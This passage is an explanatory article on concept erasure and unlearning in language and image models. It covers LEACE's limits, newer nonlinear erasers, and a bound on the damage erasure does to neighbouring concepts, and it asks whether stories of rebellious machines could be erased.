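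Erasing a more pervasive concept harmed prediction far more. Belrose and colleagues removed part of speech (whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on) from the input to every layer of several language models. Prediction error rose from 0.66 to 1.84 bits per byte in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model and from 0.62 to 3.20 in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. The erased Pythia model did worse than predicting from token frequencies alone, which would score 2.66 on the same data. Removing the same number of random directions had almost no effect. Grammar is an extreme case because every sentence depends on it, and the researchers wanted to see the procedure tried on much narrower concepts.

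### Where a linear eraser finds nothing to remove

Four points are enough to show the limit of the guarantee. Give $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ the label $+1$, and $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ the label $-1$, so that the label is the product of the coordinates, $z=x_1x_2$. The two points in each class average to $(0,0)$. The covariance of the label with the first coordinate is

$$\mathbb{E}[x_1 z]=\mathbb{E}[x_1^2x_2]=\mathbb{E}[x_2]=0$$

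and the same holds for the second. $\Sigma_{XZ}$ and $P$ are therefore zero, and LEACE leaves every point where it was. A reader who multiplies the coordinates still recovers every label. Even a straight line can put three of the four points on the correct side, because the guarantee concerns average loss and not the number of correct answers.

A stereotype can have the same structure. If the first coordinate distinguishes women from men and the second distinguishes nurses from engineers, the label separates the combinations that fit the stereotype from those that don't, and neither gender nor job alone predicts the label. A developer could erase gender or job, but the unwanted part is the link between them. The same applies if the coordinates distinguish machines from people and rebels from loyal servants. A real network might also have a separate direction for machines that rebel, which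 a linear eraser could find, but there is no guarantee that such a direction exists.

Belrose and colleagues conjectured that no practical method can prevent every nonlinear classifier from detecting a concept without destroying other information, unless the method uses detailed knowledge of how the data was generated. In the worst case, the activations could contain the concept in a form as hard to read as an encrypted message.

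### Erasing against nonlinear readers

Newer methods try to match the whole distribution of activations across labels, not just the average. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) does this by projecting the activations onto fewer dimensions. In the four-point example, keeping only the first coordinate would work, because both classes then take the values 1 and −1 equally often. But the second coordinate, which might represent the person's job, is lost. Keeping more dimensions preserves more of the other information but can also leave more of the concept in place.

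Earlier nonlinear erasers removed less of a concept than their designers hoped. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) tested several by trying to erase gender from a fine-tuned BERT's representations of biographies, and race (inferred from dialect) from its representations of tweets. Even after the best of these erasers, a nonlinear classifier still predicted the concept 12 to 14 points above chance. The paper's own method, Obliviator, reduces a measure of statistical dependence between the representations and the concept step by step, until such classifiers perform close to chance.

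Erasing gender this thoroughly reduced profession accuracy less in LLaMA and DeepSeek than in BERT and GPT-2, which are older and weaker. In DeepSeek, accuracy fell only slightly when the eraser could use the profession labels. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the loss reflects the associations a particular model has learned and not necessarily a real-world link between gender and profession. Erasing dialect from the representations of tweets removed more of the sentiment when the sample used to fit the eraser was skewed, with most of the happy tweets in African American English and most of the sad ones not.

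Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, reduced the cost further. They train an encoder $e$ to compress the activations $x$ and a decoder $d$ to rebuild them, with the concept label $c$ supplied to the decoder separately. In simplified form, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-d(e(x),c)\rVert^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(e(x),c)$$

HSIC measures dependence and is zero only if the encoded vector carries no information about the label. Since the decoder already has the label, the encoder can drop that information and keep the rest. On BERT's representations of biographies, gender accuracy fell to about 56%, roughly chance, while profession accuracy stayed at about 74%. With Obliviator, profession accuracy was only 56 to 61% at the same level of erasure.

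Their proof that such an eraser can be perfect assumes that the concept is statistically independent of everything worth keeping. They point out that if the two are entangled, no eraser can fully remove the concept and fully preserve the rest. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) presents another eraser that is guaranteed to be perfect, but it requires knowing the distribution of the representations, which is hard to estimate from little data.

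In most of these tests, a separate classifier uses the erased vectors, and the language model itself doesn't change. A résumé-screening program might become fairer this way, but the language model would write the same stories as before. Simai and colleagues also tested text generation, using their decoder to shift the activations of Qwen2.5-7B from "toxic" to "non-toxic" at every step.

| Steering strength | Toxicity | Perplexity | Similarity to the prompt |
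|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.163 | 3.44 | 0.387 |
| 1 | 0.074 | 3.81 | 0.352 |
| 2 | 0.037 | 4.77 | 0.303 |
| 3 | 0.018 | 6.86 | 0.263 |

Halving toxicity did little harm, but cutting it by almost 90% doubled perplexity, measured with the original model, and made the text drift from the subject of the prompt.

### Concepts that go with something useful

Even linear erasure runs into trouble when the unwanted concept is associated with a useful one. Suppose that more women than men are nurses, and that a developer wants to hide gender while still being able to identify nurses. Let $\pi_1$ be the share of nurses among the women and $\pi_0$ the share among the men. Suppose an eraser hides gender among the nurses and also among everyone else. Any linear score $s$ then has one average for nurses, $m_1$, and one for other people, $m_0$, whatever their gender. Across the whole population, however,

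$$\mathbb{E}[s\mid \text{woman}]-\mathbb{E}[s\mid \text{man}]=(\pi_1-\pi_0)(m_1-m_0)$$

Gender is hidden there as well only if the right side is zero. Since $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ differ, $m_1$ must then equal $m_0$, so no linear score can pick out the nurses.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a general proof of this conflict in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* and tested it on image models. They used 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities, and chest X-rays in which the presence of a chest tube is strongly associated with the diagnosis. After LEACE, all four models tested on the photographs still leaked the sensitive attribute among images with the same value of the useful one. An audit of all the images together can miss this leak, and it missed more when the two attributes were more closely associated. A version of LEACE that works within each group recovered most of the accuracy lost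 on the X-rays, but it leaves the association in place, so anyone who knows the diagnosis can still guess whether a chest tube is present.

This may be why the gender gap in the biographies returned when Belrose and colleagues refitted their classifier. They had equalised the averages for women and men over all the biographies, but not within each profession. Stories about rebellious machines present the same difficulty. If machines betray people more often than other characters do, erasing betrayal must either weaken the model's concept of a machine or leave betrayal detectable in its representations of machines.

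### Overlapping regions in image models

*You Can't Have It Both Ways* treats a concept as a region and not as a direction. The researchers studied Stable Diffusion v1.4, which draws pictures from written prompts. They recorded the activations at one layer, halfway through the drawing process, and averaged them into one vector for each prompt. The region of "horse" consists of the vectors from all prompts that produce a picture of a horse. Let $R_u$ be the region of the concept to remove and $R_c$ that of another concept $c$, each widened by a small margin. The entanglement coefficient is

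$$\kappa=\frac{\mathrm{vol}\big(R_u\cap\bigcup_{c\neq u}R_c\big)}{\mathrm{vol}(R_u)}$$

or the share of the target's region that other concepts also occupy. Li and colleagues' measure for toxicity compared single directions instead.

Nobody can compute volumes in so many dimensions, so the team estimated $\kappa$ from 50 prompts per concept. They counted how many of the target's points lay at least as close to a neighbouring concept's point as the target's points typically lay to one another. The estimate was 0.89 for "dog" and 0.27 for "castle". The number of neighbours made little difference. "Mare" alone covered 78% of the region for "horse", and adding six more neighbours raised this only to 81%.

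Two more quantities describe the result of an erasure. The edited model must draw the target with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$, whatever the prompt. Its activations on prompts for other concepts may move by a distance of at most $\gamma$ on average. The theorem is

$$\gamma\ \ge\ \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

where $L$ limits how quickly the probability of drawing a concept can change as the activations move. If $\kappa$ is above zero, perfect erasure ($\varepsilon=0$) and perfect preservation ($\gamma=0$) are incompatible.

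The proof starts with a prompt that produced a horse with certainty before the edit. After the edit, the probability is at most $\varepsilon$, so it has fallen by at least $1-\varepsilon$. By the definition of $L$, the activations for that prompt must have moved by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. The proof then assumes that at least a share $\kappa$ of the prompts for other concepts fall in the overlap, and that the edit moves their activations just as far. Multiplying the share by the distance gives the bound.

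The measured value of $L$ was about 0.174. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.05, horse prompts would have to move by at least 5.5, and with $\kappa$ at 0.81, other concepts would have to move by at least 4.4 on average. The damage from one method, TRUST, spread mainly to related concepts. It moved horse prompts by 15.8, prompts for ponies, donkeys and deer by 8.8, and prompts for castles and cars by 3.1.

### Thirteen ways to erase a horse

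The team then compared thirteen methods on five targets: dog, bear, horse, cat and castle. A classifier chose the best match for each picture from 65 labels. The first column of numbers shows how often the target was absent when the prompt named it. The second shows how accurately the model could still draw neighbouring concepts, as a percentage of the original model's accuracy.

| Method | How it works | Target absent (%) | Neighbours preserved (%) |
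|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | Edits weights by a formula | 80.6 | 88.6 |
| SEOT | Acts during generation | 82.6 | 85.1 |
| ESD | Fine-tuning | 80.7 | 80.6 |
| TRUST | Fine-tuning | 94.2 | 76.4 |
| EDiff | Fine-tuning | 79.4 | 73.4 |
| CPE | Fine-tuning | 99.6 | 71.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | Fine-tuning against attacks | 98.5 | 71.5 |
| SAFREE | Acts during generation | 91.4 | 64.7 |
| SAeUron | Acts during generation | 78.4 | 59.0 |
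| SLD | Acts during generation | 99.6 | 58.8 |
| SalUn | Fine-tuning | 93.7 | 58.4 |
| RECE | Edits weights by a formula | 99.4 | 56.1 |
| STEREO | Fine-tuning against attacks | 99.8 | 18.0 |

No method scored both above 90 in the first column and above 80 in the second. The researchers also used indirect prompts, such as one about a jockey at a racetrack. With these prompts, the original model drew the target 58.7% of the time. That fell to 3.5% after STEREO and 24.5% after the gentler SEOT.

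The erasure method matters at least as much as the overlap, though. With SLD, the target returned in only 0.5% of the indirect prompts, less often than with STEREO, yet SLD preserved neighbours three times as well. When the target was "castle", STEREO and AdvUnlearn both removed the castle from every picture whose prompt named it, but STEREO scored 31.96 on preservation and AdvUnlearn scored 83.10, so most of STEREO's damage there was avoidable.

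STEREO's preservation score fell steadily as $\kappa$ rose, from 31.96 for castle to 27.60 for cat, 14.71 for horse, 13.75 for bear and 1.81 for dog. The trend was much weaker when the team tried four methods on five more targets, with the average score dropping only from 65.0 for snake ($\kappa$ of 0.37) to 58.8 for car (0.83). Still, in the target-by-target results, the only scores above 90 and 80 were for castle and snake, the two targets with the least overlap.

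The choice of neighbours is a more basic problem. The neighbours for "dog" were puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever, which are all dogs. A model that has forgotten dogs should be unable to draw a labrador, so STEREO's score of 1.81 could count as a success. The neighbours for "horse" include mares and stallions as well as donkeys and zebras. Part of the apparent conflict between erasure and preservation comes from requiring a model to forget a category but still draw its members.

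In *Automating Evaluation of Diffusion Model Unlearning with (Vision-) Language Model World Knowledge*, Yeats, Hannan and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in one test. They used ESD to erase Mickey Mouse and found more damage to similar characters, such as Donald Duck and Goofy, than to less similar ones. They also had a language model write prompts that hinted at an erased concept without naming it. For the style of Van Gogh, erased with a method called Receler, some of these prompts brought the style back 60 to 80 percentage points more often than naming the painter did. A style is closer to a diffuse concept than a horse is, but a prompt that describes the brushwork may itself supply part of what was erased.

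### Weak points in the proof

The second step of the proof uses $\kappa$, the share of the *target's* region that overlaps with other concepts, where the bound needs the share of *other concepts'* prompts that fall in the overlap. If the classifier's 65 labels are the full list of concepts, "horse" has seven neighbours among the other 64, and the paper reports almost no overlap beyond the neighbours. Even if every prompt for those seven fell in the overlap, they would make up only 11% of the prompts for other concepts, not 81%. The researchers state their assumption that the two shares are equal, but it seems implausible when most concepts are unrelated to the target. A safer version of the bound would replace $\kappa$ with the share of other concepts' prompts in the overlap. Perfect erasure would still do some damage, but the average could be much smaller, with most of the damage falling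 on a few neighbours.

The proof also assumes that an edit moves nearby points by similar amounts, so it extends the minimum movement from horse prompts to nearby donkey prompts. This is reasonable for an imprecise edit, but the bound would not apply to an edit that distinguished horses from donkeys more precisely. The original model evidently distinguishes them, since it draws both correctly.

The measured constants are too unstable to predict how much damage an erasure will do. The $\kappa$ of "castle" is 0.27 halfway through the drawing process but 0.77 near the beginning, and it is 0.72 in SDXL, a newer model. Working backwards from STEREO's results gives an $L$ of about 0.0034, roughly a fiftieth of the direct estimate. The researchers attribute this gap to a difference between local and global behaviour, but the two estimates also come from different layers and use different units.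 The order of the concepts by $\kappa$ is more stable, so $\kappa$ is more useful for ranking targets than for calculating the damage.

### Would the bound apply to stories?

The researchers tested only objects, and only in image models. Their general argument isn't specific to images, and Dahal and colleagues' experiments with facts in language models are consistent with it, since unlearning did the most damage to facts whose representations were most similar to those of the unlearned facts. But three parts of the argument are harder to apply to a narrative.

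A classifier can detect a horse in a picture fairly reliably, but the region of a narrative would depend on which texts count as instances of it, and even careful readers disagree about which ones do. The theorem also uses one vector per prompt, whereas a story develops over thousands of tokens and may not become a story of rebellion until the last page. Even for images, the measurement depends on the type of network. On FLUX, a newer generator that processes text and image together, ESD again damaged neighbouring concepts far more than unrelated ones, but the estimate of $\kappa$ was near 1 even for unrelated pairs. A language model has no separate layer that links a prompt to a picture, so researchers would need a different way to measure overlap.

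Requiring erasure to hold for every prompt is even stricter for text, because a user can paste a story about a murderous computer into the prompt and ask for a copy. A model with a low $\varepsilon$ on that prompt would have to be bad at copying, regardless of the geometry of its concepts.

If someone did measure $\kappa$ for the rebellious machine, it would probably be high. Removing the story so thoroughly that no prompt could bring it back would then damage the model's grasp of at least some neighbouring concepts. Those concepts, such as AI safety research, would be more worth keeping than beagles are to someone who wants to erase the concept of dogs.

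A developer who only wants the model to stop acting like HAL 9000 by default doesn't need that kind of removal. The bound applies to the prompt most likely to bring the concept back, so it sets no minimum on what the developer must sacrifice to change the model's behavior in ordinary use.
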